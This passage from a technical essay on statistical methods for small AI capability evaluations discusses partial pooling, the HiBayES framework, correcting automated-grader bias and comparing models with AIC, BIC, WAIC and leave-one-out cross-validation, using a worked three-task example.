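The intraclass correlation indicates how much pooling is justified. If the true rates of different tasks follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, then *r* = 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1). A Beta(4, 6) prior implies an *r* of 0.09, far below the values on GAIA and FRAMES. With the same average of 40% but an *r* of 0.5, the prior would be Beta(0.4, 0.6), and the three estimates would be 22%, 40% and 58%, almost the same as the separate ones. So it is inconsistent for an evaluator to claim that tasks differ widely when calculating the effective sample size and then pool them strongly.

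A full hierarchical model estimates the spread between tasks from the data instead of taking it from earlier systems, but three tasks are too few for this. If all three had the same true rate, chance alone would divide twelve successes at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time, so the data are little evidence of whether the tasks differ. In simulations of online product tests, *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (2023) found that hierarchical estimates had smaller errors than separate ones, and that the advantage grew with the number of rates estimated. The method is most useful to an evaluator with many similar tasks and few runs of each.

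### HiBayES

AISI published a general framework for such analyses in 2025. HiBayES treats evaluation data as nested: runs belong to questions or tasks, these belong to subdomains such as a particular coding benchmark, and the subdomains belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. The simplest version has only domains. If the system answers *s* of *n* questions correctly in domain *j*, the statistical model is

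*s*ⱼ ~ Binomial( *n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ )

logit( *p*ⱼ ) ~ Normal( *μ*, *σ* )

The first line is the binomial likelihood used for single success rates. The second models the domains' rates, on the logit scale, as draws from a shared normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Both *μ* and *σ* have priors, and a small *σ* means strong pooling. Further levels add similar lines.

No simple formula gives the posterior, so the software draws values from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method in which each draw depends on the last. HiBayES runs four chains of draws from separate starting points and recommends checking that the chains agree, that the sampler reports few or no numerical failures, and that the draws contain enough independent information. It also recommends simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, to see whether the priors imply plausible results. The checks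 on the chains test only whether the computer has calculated the posterior correctly, so a badly chosen statistical model can pass all of them.

The paper works through three examples:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because the reasoning questions are so numerous. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both.
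- A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o covered four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both found GPT-4o ahead on one coding benchmark (47% to 53%, against 34% to 40%) and one reading benchmark (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%).
- Four AI systems attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, with ten runs per task and system at most settings. They usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. A plain binomial model fits such data poorly, so AISI let each task have its own rate from a beta distribution, which makes the model *beta-binomial*. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

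AISI claims that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. None of the examples tests this. The first two have thousands of questions, and the third has 11,650 runs in total. Each GAIA task had only ten runs per system, but its estimate could draw on 164 other tasks. In an evaluation with three tasks, each task's estimate can draw on only two others.

With so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior for *σ*. In the first example, that prior is half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which assumes that domains near 50% differ by only a few percentage points. That example has thousands of questions, enough to outweigh the prior and produce estimates as far apart as 47% and 84%. With the same prior, the estimates for tasks A and C above would differ by only about one percentage point, compared with the observed 40. With a scale of 0.5, which AISI used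 for individual GAIA tasks, they would differ by roughly ten points. HiBayES can produce an estimate from 30 runs, but evaluators should report how much it changes under other reasonable priors.

### The comparison with the cluster bootstrap

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compared HiBayES with three simpler methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, and the cluster bootstrap. The tests used two question-and-answer datasets and one benchmark of agent tasks, where the researchers also varied the amount of data.

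They report that the two methods that ignore the nesting gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI systems. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the nesting, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. The hierarchical Bayesian models were less biased on the question-and-answer benchmarks and the most stable on the agent tasks. On the agent tasks, their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

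The stability result is weaker evidence than it sounds. A prior steadies an estimate by pulling it towards a fixed value, and a method that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. A better test is whether the intervals still contain the true value when there are few data, which simulations with known true rates, like those of Bowyer and colleagues, would check directly. The bias result also depends on what the researchers took as the true rates, because these aren't known for real benchmarks. The comparison doesn't appear to be independent either, because it promotes the HiBayES package, and the programme of ICML's workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists HiBayES's five authors among its contributors.

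Other researchers make a more limited case for hierarchical models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) finds them useful when some tasks have far fewer questions than others, but notes that priors can be hard to choose and the models harder to fit than a bootstrap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods for sparse data, but the two gave very different estimates of how much of the variation in scores arises because particular systems do well on particular tasks. On the same benchmarks, the estimated share was 40% to 57% with a nonparametric method and 1% to 11% with a Bayesian one.

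### Overlapping intervals and many comparisons

HiBayES also includes a rule for comparing two AI systems by their 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the systems differ. If they overlap in part, the result is inconclusive. If one interval lies wholly inside the other, the systems perform equally well. AISI presents this last conclusion as a great advantage over significance tests, which can't show that two systems are the same.

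Arawjo objects that checking by eye whether error bars overlap does not show whether two systems differ, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose one system succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and another in 55 of 100. With uniform priors, their 95% credible intervals run from 31% to 50% and from 45% to 64%. These overlap, so the result is inconclusive under a rule that requires no overlap. But the 95% credible interval for the difference itself runs from about 1 to 28 percentage points, which excludes zero. When the two systems' intervals are equally wide, the no-overlap rule requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as the interval for the difference does. Using the rule therefore rarely leads to a false claim of a difference, but it misses many real ones.

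Declaring two systems equal is a more serious mistake. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, which gives a credible interval from 11% to 61%. A system with 45 successes in 100 runs would have an interval from 36% to 55%. Because the second interval lies inside the first, the rule would declare the two systems equally able, even though their true rates could differ by 30 points. Fewer runs produce a wider interval, which contains the intervals of more systems, so the rule counts a lack of data as evidence that a new system is no more dangerous than an old one.

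Some of the same AISI researchers adopted a better rule two months later in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). They use a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences that the analyst considers too small to matter. Two things count as equivalent only if the whole credible interval for their difference falls inside that range. The range they mention, from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale, corresponds to about 4.5 percentage points either way for rates near 50%. To show equivalence within this range, an evaluator would need about 950 runs of each system, even if the observed rates were identical. HiBayES can calculate the interval for a difference from its posterior draws, so users can adopt this rule without changing the statistical model.

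AISI also claims that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one statistical model estimates all the rates at once. But estimating the rates together doesn't remove the need for a correction unless the model also pools them. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally able systems on 20 unrelated tasks and gives every rate a uniform prior. Whether the evaluator fits one model or 20, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 95% intervals for the difference between the systems wrongly excludes zero.

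Partial pooling reduces the problem by pulling the most extreme results, which are often the luckiest, towards the average. If the priors describe the real spread of differences well, each posterior probability needs no adjustment for the number of comparisons. That is a reasonable defence of the claim, but pooling doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance of at least one false finding across the whole set, as Arawjo's corrections do. The protection from pooling also depends on the prior for the spread, which can't be checked with only a handful of tasks. The pooling that tempers lucky results also turned nine successes in ten into 65%.

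### When the grader is wrong

So far every result has been a correctly scored success or failure. A program can check whether an AI system has retrieved a hidden string, but for long written answers evaluators often use an *automated grader*, a second AI system that scores the output of the first. Its errors bias the success rate, and more runs do not remove that bias. If the true rate is *θ*, the rate that the grader reports will on average be

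*θ* × (share of real successes it passes) + (1 − *θ*) × (share of real failures it passes)

Suppose that a grader passes 90% of real successes and 5% of real failures. A true success rate of 60% would then be measured as 56%, which may not matter much, but a true rate of 2% would be measured as 6.7%, and most of the reported successes would be false. When real successes are rare, wrongly passed failures can outnumber them even if the grader passes only a small share of failures.

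A constant error partly cancels when evaluators compare two AI systems, but graders' errors are often not constant. Dubois and colleagues cite studies in which graders favoured longer answers, certain styles, or output from the same AI system as the grader itself. They propose modelling the score as depending on both the system under test and the grader, and estimating both effects from answers scored by both people and the automated grader. An extra term in the model can show whether the grader favours a particular system. Their demonstrations use simulated data, so they don't measure how common such biases are.

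*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the rate itself. An evaluator has the automated grader score everything, asks people to score a random sample, and uses the sample to estimate how far the grader is off:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all items + average of (human score − grader's score) on the sample

For example, a grader passes 12% of 1,000 transcripts. People label 100 of them at random and pass nine, while the grader passes 13 of the same 100. The correction is −4 percentage points, which lowers the estimated pass rate from 12% to 8%. A refinement called power tuning gives the grader's scores less weight when they are less accurate. If the people and the grader both passed eight of the 100 transcripts, the best weight would be about 0.6 and the estimate 8.4%. That estimate's standard error would be 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the human labels alone.

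The benefit depends on the squared correlation *ρ*² between human and automated scores. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

effective labels = (human labels) / ( 1 − *ρ*² (1 − human labels / all items) )

In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.5, so the 100 labels are as informative as about 183 would be alone. Based on his simulations, Arawjo advises aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels as informative as about one and a half times as many, and abandoning the grader if *ρ*² falls below 0.2. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and accepts no fewer than 15. The labelled items must be a random sample, and evaluators must not use them to improve the grader, or the correction will underestimate the grader's errors. His package requires at least 50 items for the correction and can't yet combine it with repeated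 runs, so an evaluation with ten runs on each of a few tasks would need a separate analysis.

In Arawjo's simulations, the correction was often most needed when the grader agreed closely with people, which is when many researchers skip it. He simulated comparisons with no real difference and counted how often tests on uncorrected grader scores found one. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was worst when standard measures of agreement were about 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". It returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased grader with an agreement of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time. Arawjo built many of the simulated graders to be badly biased, so these figures show what can go wrong and are not typical rates.

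A likely explanation is that agreement and false positives depend on different kinds of error. Random mistakes lower agreement, but they also make any difference between two conditions harder to detect. As they disappear, agreement rises, and a grader's small systematic preference for one condition shows up as a statistically significant difference.

Such a preference can also hide a real difference. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a grader that favoured long answers compared two versions of an AI tool that gives written feedback after a practice job interview. Across 60 practice sessions, it scored the version with shorter feedback 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, which looked like a tie. The grader's agreement with human scores was 0.83. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version, the version with shorter feedback was ahead by 1.43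 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Rare successes are hard to measure even with the correction. If the true rate is 2%, a random sample of 30 transcripts has a 55% chance of containing no successes, and such a sample can't show how many successes the grader misses. The grader and the human labellers may also agree on all 30, in which case the correction treats the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests handling full agreement by adding two imaginary items to each condition's labelled sample, one that the grader wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, and disclosing them in the report.

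## Fit to the data in hand and prediction of new data

An evaluator might count two, four and six successes in ten runs each of tasks A, B and C. The evaluator could then estimate three separate rates, one common rate or three partially pooled rates. These are three statistical models of the same 30 results, and the evaluator has to choose one before predicting the results of further runs. Choosing by fit to the existing results can never favour the common rate over separate rates, whatever the data.

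### Why the more flexible statistical model always fits

The likelihood of the 30 results is the product of the probabilities that a statistical model gives to each of them. Such products are tiny, so statisticians add up the natural logarithms instead. For a task with *s* successes in *n* runs, the log likelihood is

*s* ln *θ* + (*n* − *s*) ln(1 − *θ*)

*Maximum likelihood* fitting picks the value of *θ* that makes this sum as large as possible, which for a single task is simply the observed rate. With separate rates, the three tasks give

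A: 2 ln 0.2 + 8 ln 0.8 = −5.004

B: 4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6 = −6.730

C: 6 ln 0.6 + 4 ln 0.4 = −6.730

and the total is −18.46. One common rate of 40% gives 12 ln 0.4 + 18 ln 0.6 = −20.19. Values closer to zero are better, and a difference of 1.73 log units means that the separate rates make the observed results e^1.73, or 5.6, times as probable.

The evaluator could have known before doing any runs that separate rates would fit at least as well as a common rate, because a common rate is the special case in which all three rates are equal. Adding a parameter to a statistical model never lowers its maximum likelihood, since the original model is still available as a special case. In the extreme case, an analyst could give each of the 30 runs its own rate, 100% for every success and 0% for every failure. The fit would be perfect, with a log likelihood of zero, but it would be no help in predicting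 the 31st run.

Suppose the evaluator runs each task ten more times and scores the old estimates on the new results. If the true rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, the log likelihood of the new results will average −18.46 under the separate estimates and −20.19 under the common one. If the true rate is 40% on every task and the first results differed only by chance, the separate estimates will average −22.05 and the common rate will again average −20.19. The separate estimates therefore predict better by 1.73 in the first case and worse by 1.86 in the second, although they fit the original 30 results better by 1.73 in both cases.

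A statistical model *overfits* when its flexibility lets it match chance patterns in the sample that will not recur in new data. Small samples make overfitting worse because chance accounts for more of the variation in them.

### Scoring a prediction

The comparison above used the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that a statistical model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a statistical model gives success a probability of 90%, a success scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and a failure scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. If an outcome occurs that was given a probability of zero, the score is minus infinity.

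*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) gives two reasons for using the logarithmic score. First, it is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. If a system's true success rate is 40%, a forecast of 40% averages −0.673 per run, a forecast of 20% averages −0.778, and a forecast of 60% averages −0.754. Second, it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Only the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions have both properties.

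A model can have a good log score and still perform poorly by another measure. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, left the log score out of one set of experiments because a higher value on test data does not necessarily mean a smaller prediction error. Gelman and colleagues say that a score should ideally reflect the gains and losses in the application, and that the log score is a general substitute when nobody can state them.

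The quantity that an evaluator would like to know is the expected log predictive density, or *elpd*, which is the average log score that a fitted statistical model would get on a new dataset of the same size:

elpd = sum over observations of E[ ln *p*(new observation | data) ]

For pass-or-fail results it takes a simple form. If run *i* has a true success rate *θ*ᵢ and the statistical model predicts success with probability *q*ᵢ, then

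elpd = sum over runs of [ *θ*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ + (1 − *θ*ᵢ) ln(1 − *q*ᵢ) ]

The averages of −22.05 and −20.19 above are elpd values. Calculating them required the true rates, which the example gave but an evaluator never has. Every predictive score in use is an attempt to estimate elpd from the data in hand, and Gelman and colleagues write that they know of no approximation that works in general.

### Akaike's correction

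In 1973, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published the best-known estimate of how much a model's fit to the data in hand overstates its fit to new data. The overstatement arises because in-sample fit uses the same data twice, once to choose the parameters and once to judge them.

In the simplest case, which Gelman and colleagues work through, *n* measurements scatter around an unknown average with a variance of 1. The log score of each measurement is a constant minus half its squared distance from the predicted average.

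1. Measured from the true average, the squared distances add up to *n* on average.
2. The analyst doesn't know the true average and uses the sample average, which is the value that makes the sum as small as possible for these particular data. The sum is therefore too small, *n* − 1 on average.
3. New measurements owe nothing to the old sample average, which misses the true average by its own sampling error. Measured from it, their squared distances add up to *n* + 1.
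4. The two sums differ by 2. Half of that is 1, so the in-sample log likelihood overstates the log score on new data by one log unit.

Half of the overstatement arises because the estimate fits the old data better than the truth would, and the other half because it fits new data worse than the truth would. The same argument applies to each parameter, so with *k* parameters the fit is overstated by about *k* log units. *Prior Intensified Information Criterion* (2021) notes that this result holds for large samples and regular statistical models, which are roughly those where the data can determine every parameter separately. The statistical model must also be close to the truth.

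Subtracting *k* from the maximised log likelihood ln *L* gives an estimate of elpd. For historical reasons Akaike multiplied the result by −2, which yields the *Akaike information criterion*:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

On this scale lower values are better, and two points of AIC correspond to one log unit.

In small samples the correction of one log unit per parameter is too weak. A refined version, AICc, adds a term that grows quickly as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations:

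AICc = AIC + 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

With three parameters, the extra term is 0.9 for 30 observations and 4 for 10 observations. Statisticians derived it for linear regression with normally distributed errors, where it is exact, but it is only a rule of thumb for pass/fail results.

### BIC and the probability that a statistical model is true

The *Bayesian information criterion* looks almost the same:

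BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

BIC's penalty is ln *n* per parameter, where AIC's is two, so BIC is the stricter of the two from eight observations upwards. BIC resembles AIC but does not estimate elpd. Gideon Schwarz introduced it in 1978 as an approximation to the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the data under a statistical model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. If an analyst considers two statistical models equally probable before seeing the data, and assumes that one of them is true, the Bayes factor gives the odds between them after seeing the data.

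BIC is meant to identify the candidate that generated the data, while AIC is meant to identify the fitted candidate that will predict new data best. The two can favour different candidates. Gelman and colleagues point out that a complicated statistical model may predict well and still have a poor BIC, and they leave BIC out of their comparison for that reason. An evaluator who knows that no two tasks are exactly equally difficult can rule out a common rate for tasks A, B and C as the source of the data. A common rate may still give better predictions if ten runs per task are too few to estimate the differences.

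Bayes factors also depend on priors, often more than predictions do. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee, 2025), a paper for astronomers who study the atmospheres of distant planets, shows this with simulated data that contain a slope. With moderately wide priors, the odds in favour of a slope were 2,465 to 1. With very wide priors, the parameter estimates hardly changed, but the odds fell to about 10 to 1. The odds fell because a wide prior spreads its probability over values that fit the data badly, and the marginal likelihood averages over all of them. Thorngren and colleagues recommend reporting a predictive criterion such as AIC alongside the Bayes factor.

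### WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

AIC judges predictions made from a single best estimate and counts every parameter in full. Neither suits partial pooling, where the prior holds the rates close together and the analyst predicts by averaging over a posterior. The *widely applicable information criterion*, which Sumio Watanabe published in 2010, handles both:

elpd (WAIC) = sum over observations of ln[ posterior average of *p*(*y*ᵢ | *θ*) ] − sum over observations of the posterior variance of ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *θ*)

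The first sum is again the fit to the observed data, but each probability is now averaged over the posterior. The second is the correction, which statisticians call the *effective number of parameters*. A parameter counts as about one if the data alone determine it, as zero if the prior fixes it completely, and as something in between if both contribute. The Beta(4, 6) prior weighs as much as the ten runs of each task, so half of the information about each rate comes from the data. The three rates should therefore count as about 1.5 parameters, and the formula gives 1.52.

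Many authors multiply WAIC by −2 to match the scale of AIC, which makes lower values better instead of higher ones. Readers therefore need to check which scale a published value uses.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation*, or LOO, needs no correction term. The analyst removes one observation, fits the statistical model to the rest, and records the log score for the observation that was missing. Doing this for every observation and adding up the scores gives

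elpd (LOO) = sum over observations of ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | all data except *y*ᵢ)

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation using only the others, which removes the main source of optimistic bias. The estimate is slightly pessimistic instead, because each prediction uses one observation fewer than the analyst has.

The obvious drawback is that *n* observations require *n* fits. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe a shortcut that needs only one. The likelihood of each observation is one factor in the posterior, so dividing by it removes that observation. An analyst who already has *S* draws *θ*ˢ from the full posterior can give each draw the weight 1/*p*(*y*ᵢ | *θ*ˢ), a technique known as *importance sampling*. The leave-one-out prediction then becomes

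*p*(*y*ᵢ | all data except *y*ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [ average over draws of 1/*p*(*y*ᵢ | *θ*ˢ) ]

This works for Task A, whose posterior under partial pooling is Beta(6, 14). The posterior average of 1/*θ* is 19/5. Its reciprocal, 5/19, is exactly the probability of success that the analyst would get by deleting one success and refitting.

With a limited number of draws, the approximation can be poor. A draw that gives the missing observation a very low probability receives a very large weight, and one or two such draws may determine the result. Vehtari and colleagues therefore smooth the largest 20% of the weights. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard family of curves for extreme values) to these weights, replace them with the values expected under the fitted curve, and cap any that are still too large. The curve's shape parameter, *k̂*, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is.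 If *k̂* exceeds 0.7 for an observation, the analyst should refit the statistical model without that observation or use one that is less sensitive to it.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes an example with statistical models of protein expression in 105 datasets. Exact LOO would have taken 125 days and the shortcut took less than a minute, although *k̂* was above 0.7 in several cases. A small safety evaluation rarely needs the shortcut, because thirty runs require only thirty fits, which an ordinary computer can usually do within minutes or hours. The shortcut may also fail in such an evaluation, because deleting the only success on a task can change the posterior a great deal.

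Watanabe proved that WAIC and LOO converge as the sample grows, and *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes this proof as a solid theoretical justification for both. In finite samples, Vehtari and colleagues prefer LOO with smoothed weights, because WAIC moves closer to in-sample fit when the prior is weak or a single observation has a strong influence.

### The three tasks, scored

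The log likelihoods of the two simpler statistical models were −18.46 for three separate rates and −20.19 for one common rate. Their AIC values are

separate: 2 × 3 + 2 × 18.46 = 42.9

common: 2 × 1 + 2 × 20.19 = 42.4

For BIC, ln 30 is 3.40, so

separate: 3 × 3.40 + 2 × 18.46 = 47.1

common: 1 × 3.40 + 2 × 20.19 = 43.8

To calculate LOO for the separate rates, remove one of task A's two successes. One success in nine runs remains, so the fitted rate is 1/9, and that is the probability given to the missing success. Removing one of the eight failures instead leaves two successes in nine runs, so the missing failure gets a probability of 7/9. The other tasks work the same way:

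A: 2 ln(1/9) + 8 ln(7/9) = −6.405

B: 4 ln(3/9) + 6 ln(5/9) = −7.921

C: 6 ln(5/9) + 4 ln(3/9) = −7.921

The total is −22.25. For the common rate, each prediction uses the other 29 runs, and the total is 12 ln(11/29) + 18 ln(17/29) = −21.25.

Under partial pooling with the Beta(4, 6) prior, nine runs remain for the task in question, and the prior adds the weight of ten more. A missing success on task A gets a probability of (4 + 1)/19 and a missing failure (6 + 7)/19. The three tasks give

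A: 2 ln(5/19) + 8 ln(13/19) = −5.706

B: 4 ln(7/19) + 6 ln(11/19) = −7.273

C: 6 ln(9/19) + 4 ln(9/19) = −7.472

and the total is −20.45. WAIC gives almost the same value, −20.45 to two decimal places.

| Score | Separate rates | Common rate | Partial pooling | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample log likelihood | −18.46 | −20.19 | −18.92 | higher |
| AIC | 42.9 | 42.4 | not defined | lower |
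| AICc | 43.9 | 42.5 | not defined | lower |
| BIC | 47.1 | 43.8 | not defined | lower |
| LOO | −22.25 | −21.25 | −20.45 | higher |

For partial pooling, the first row uses posterior averages, as WAIC does. The separate rates rank first on in-sample fit but last on LOO. Their two scores differ by 3.8 log units, somewhat more than the three that AIC subtracts, because ten runs per task are fewer than Akaike's argument requires.

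The LOO ranking depends on more than the pooling, though. Partial pooling also has a prior based on earlier AI systems, while the other two columns rely on maximum likelihood. To separate the two effects, an analyst can calculate LOO for one rate per task and for a common rate under the same priors:

| How the rates are estimated | One rate per task | One common rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −22.25 | −21.25 |
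| Uniform prior | −21.32 | −21.17 |
| Beta(4, 6) prior | −20.45 | −20.97 |
| Beta(2, 8) prior | −21.38 | −21.19 |

Most of the common rate's advantage disappears with a uniform prior, because much of it came from the extreme predictions that maximum likelihood makes from nine runs. (If task A had produced one success instead of two, leaving that success out would have given a predicted rate of zero and a total score of minus infinity.) With the Beta(4, 6) prior, one rate per task is ahead. But that prior has an average of 40%, which happens to match the average of the new results. If the earlier systems had succeeded 20% of the time, the prior would have been Beta(2, 8), and partial pooling would have done slightly worse than a common rate. Predicting 40% for every task, based only on the earlier systems, would score −20.19, better than every entry in the table. The 30 results support the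 earlier average of 40% rather well but provide little evidence about whether the tasks differ.

BIC depends on the choice of *n*, which is easy to overlook. The calculation above counted 30 runs, but some statistical software takes the data as three rows, one per task, and sets *n* to 3. BIC is then 40.2 for separate rates and 41.5 for a common rate, so separate rates now have the lower BIC, reversing the earlier result. AICc becomes meaningless for the separate rates because *n* − *k* − 1 is −1, so the term meant to add an extra penalty subtracts 24 points instead.

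Even with *n* = 30, BIC only roughly approximates the Bayes factor. The BIC difference of 3.4 points corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of a common rate, but the exact Bayes factor is almost even with uniform priors and 1.7 to 1 in favour of separate rates with Beta(4, 6) priors. BIC leaves out the terms that stay constant as *n* grows, and at this sample size those terms are large enough to change the conclusion.

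### New runs or new tasks

Leaving out one run at a time tests how well a statistical model predicts another run of task A, B or C. An evaluator who wants to know about a fourth task of the same kind should leave out one task at a time and predict all ten of its results. Separate rates then give no prediction, because the estimate for C doesn't use the results on A and B. A common rate, estimated each time from the other two tasks, gives 50% for task A, 40% for B and 30% for C, with a total score of −22.31. Partial pooling with the Beta(4, 6) prior scores −20.38. It does better mainly because the prior's average of 40% again happens to match the new results. A fixed forecast of 40% for every task would score −20.19. The prior also allows for a new task being easier or harder than average, but this matters less, since giving the common rate's three forecasts the same spread as the prior would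 raise their total only to −21.52.

Gelman and colleagues faced the same problem with well-known data from a coaching programme for a school test in eight American high schools. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. They compared three models: a separate effect for each school, one effect for all schools, and a hierarchical model. On the AIC scale, where lower is better, WAIC was 68.2 for separate effects, 61.2 for a common effect and 61.8 for the hierarchical model. LOO was 60.8 for the common effect and 62.8 for the hierarchical model. They could not compute LOO for separate effects because each school had only one result.

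The common-effect model had the best predictive scores, but the researchers preferred the hierarchical model. They did not believe that the programme worked equally well in every school, and they were unwilling to say that the school with a gain of 28 points was no more likely to have benefited than the one with −3. The data were too imprecise to reveal a difference between schools, which does not mean there was none. Similarly, an evaluator who has good reason to think that task C is easier for the system than the other two tasks need not abandon that view because a model with a common rate for all three has a predictive score that is better by one log unit or less.

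### Choosing a score for the purpose

AISI used WAIC in its HiBayES paper to compare three statistical models of the GAIA results. Two included the effect of reasoning effort, one with a beta-binomial likelihood and the other with a binomial likelihood. The third was a binomial model without reasoning effort. The beta-binomial model had the best WAIC. This supports AISI's advice to use beta-binomial models for agent tasks, because the binomial model with reasoning effort differs from it only in the likelihood. AISI also treats the result as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the third model differs from the beta-binomial model in both likelihood and reasoning effort, and the better score could come from either. Comparing the two binomial models isolates the effect of reasoning effort.

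AISI says it is interested in prediction because evaluators want to know how AI systems will perform in real-world deployment. But WAIC and LOO estimate only the score on new data from the same process, which here means further attempts at such tasks with the same tools and limits.

The in-sample description is the right record of what the system did, and no correction for model flexibility should alter the counts. Overfitting becomes a danger only when someone uses the observed rates as forecasts. A predictive score then helps to decide how much of the difference between tasks to expect in new runs, and whether the influence of the evaluator's priors is justified.

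Neither kind of score is enough to decide whether the system is safe to release. LOO adds up the log scores of all the runs with equal weight, but a release decision may depend on one dangerous task. Suppose task C is the dangerous one and the system had completed it eight times instead of six. Partial pooling with the Beta(4, 6) prior would then score −19.35 in total, and separate rates with uniform priors −19.60, so pooling would have the better LOO score. But pooling would predict task C worse (−6.37 against −5.96), and its overall lead would come entirely from tasks A and B.

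## How far information criteria can be trusted on small samples

For the 30 results on tasks A, B and C, partial pooling had the best LOO score, −20.45, ahead of a common rate at −21.25 and separate rates at −22.25. Another 30 runs would have produced different scores and perhaps a different order. Before choosing a statistical model on this evidence, an evaluator needs to know how large a lead could arise by chance alone.

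### The error in a difference

A LOO score is a sum of log scores, one for each run, so an analyst can compare two statistical models run by run. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between their log scores for run *i*, the standard error of the total difference is

√( [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × sum over runs of (*d*ᵢ − average *d*)² )

This is a paired comparison, like the earlier one between two AI systems on the same tasks. Every statistical model predicts some results poorly, and subtracting the scores run by run removes the error they share. The standard error of the difference between partial pooling and a common rate is 1.0 with pairing, but would be 1.9 if the two scores were treated as unrelated.

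| Comparison | Lead in LOO | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Partial pooling over a common rate | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Partial pooling over separate rates | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| A common rate over separate rates | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Every lead is less than 1.5 times its standard error. If the errors were normally distributed, partial pooling would still have a 79% chance of predicting better than a common rate.

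That 79% is probably too confident. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) tested the paired standard error on simulated data, where they knew which statistical model predicted better. They compared two regressions, one with an extra predictor, on 2,000 datasets for each combination of conditions, with 16 to 1,024 observations per dataset. The standard error was usually too small when the dataset was small or the two regressions made similar predictions. Outliers that neither regression could explain also biased the estimated difference itself. As a rough guide, the researchers call the standard error less reliable below 100 observations, and say that small differences need more observations.

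Similar statistical models cause trouble because the same accident of sampling affects both the LOO score and the real quality of the predictions, in opposite directions. Suppose again that *n* measurements scatter around an average with a variance of 1. One statistical model happens to fix the average at its true value, and a more flexible one estimates it from the data. Let *z* be the distance between the sample average and the true one, in standard errors. Then, approximately,

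estimated lead of the flexible model = *z*²/2 − 1

real lead of the flexible model = −*z*²/2

The average of *z*² is 1, so both leads average −0.5 and LOO is right on average. But if *z* is 2, LOO puts the flexible model ahead by one log unit when that model will predict worse by two. LOO prefers the flexible model whenever *z*² exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time however large the sample is. The paired standard error is close to |*z*|, so it is below about 0.7 in half of all samples, while the real standard deviation of LOO's error is 1.4.

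Sivula and colleagues found the same negative relation in their simulations when the extra predictor had no effect. A bootstrap version of the uncertainty estimate did no better in practice. They also tested other kinds of data, including counts and a hierarchical example with four groups, but not pass-or-fail results. They expect similar problems in other common settings.

### The rule of four

In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) gives a working rule that he credits to this research. If two statistical models differ by less than 4 in elpd (8 on the AIC scale), the difference is small and the analyst should not use it to distinguish them. The difference is worth comparing with its standard error only if it is above 4. All three leads in the table are well below 4. The gap between separate effects and a common effect in the school-coaching data is also below 4, at 3.5 log units (7.0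 on the AIC scale).

A lead above 4 isn't necessarily convincing either. An answer in *Interpreting elpd_diff*, a discussion on the forum for the Stan statistical software, describes a lead of one standard error as definitely too small and suggests that about five standard errors starts to be safe. Even that advice assumes that the sample is not small and the analyst has checked the statistical model against the data.

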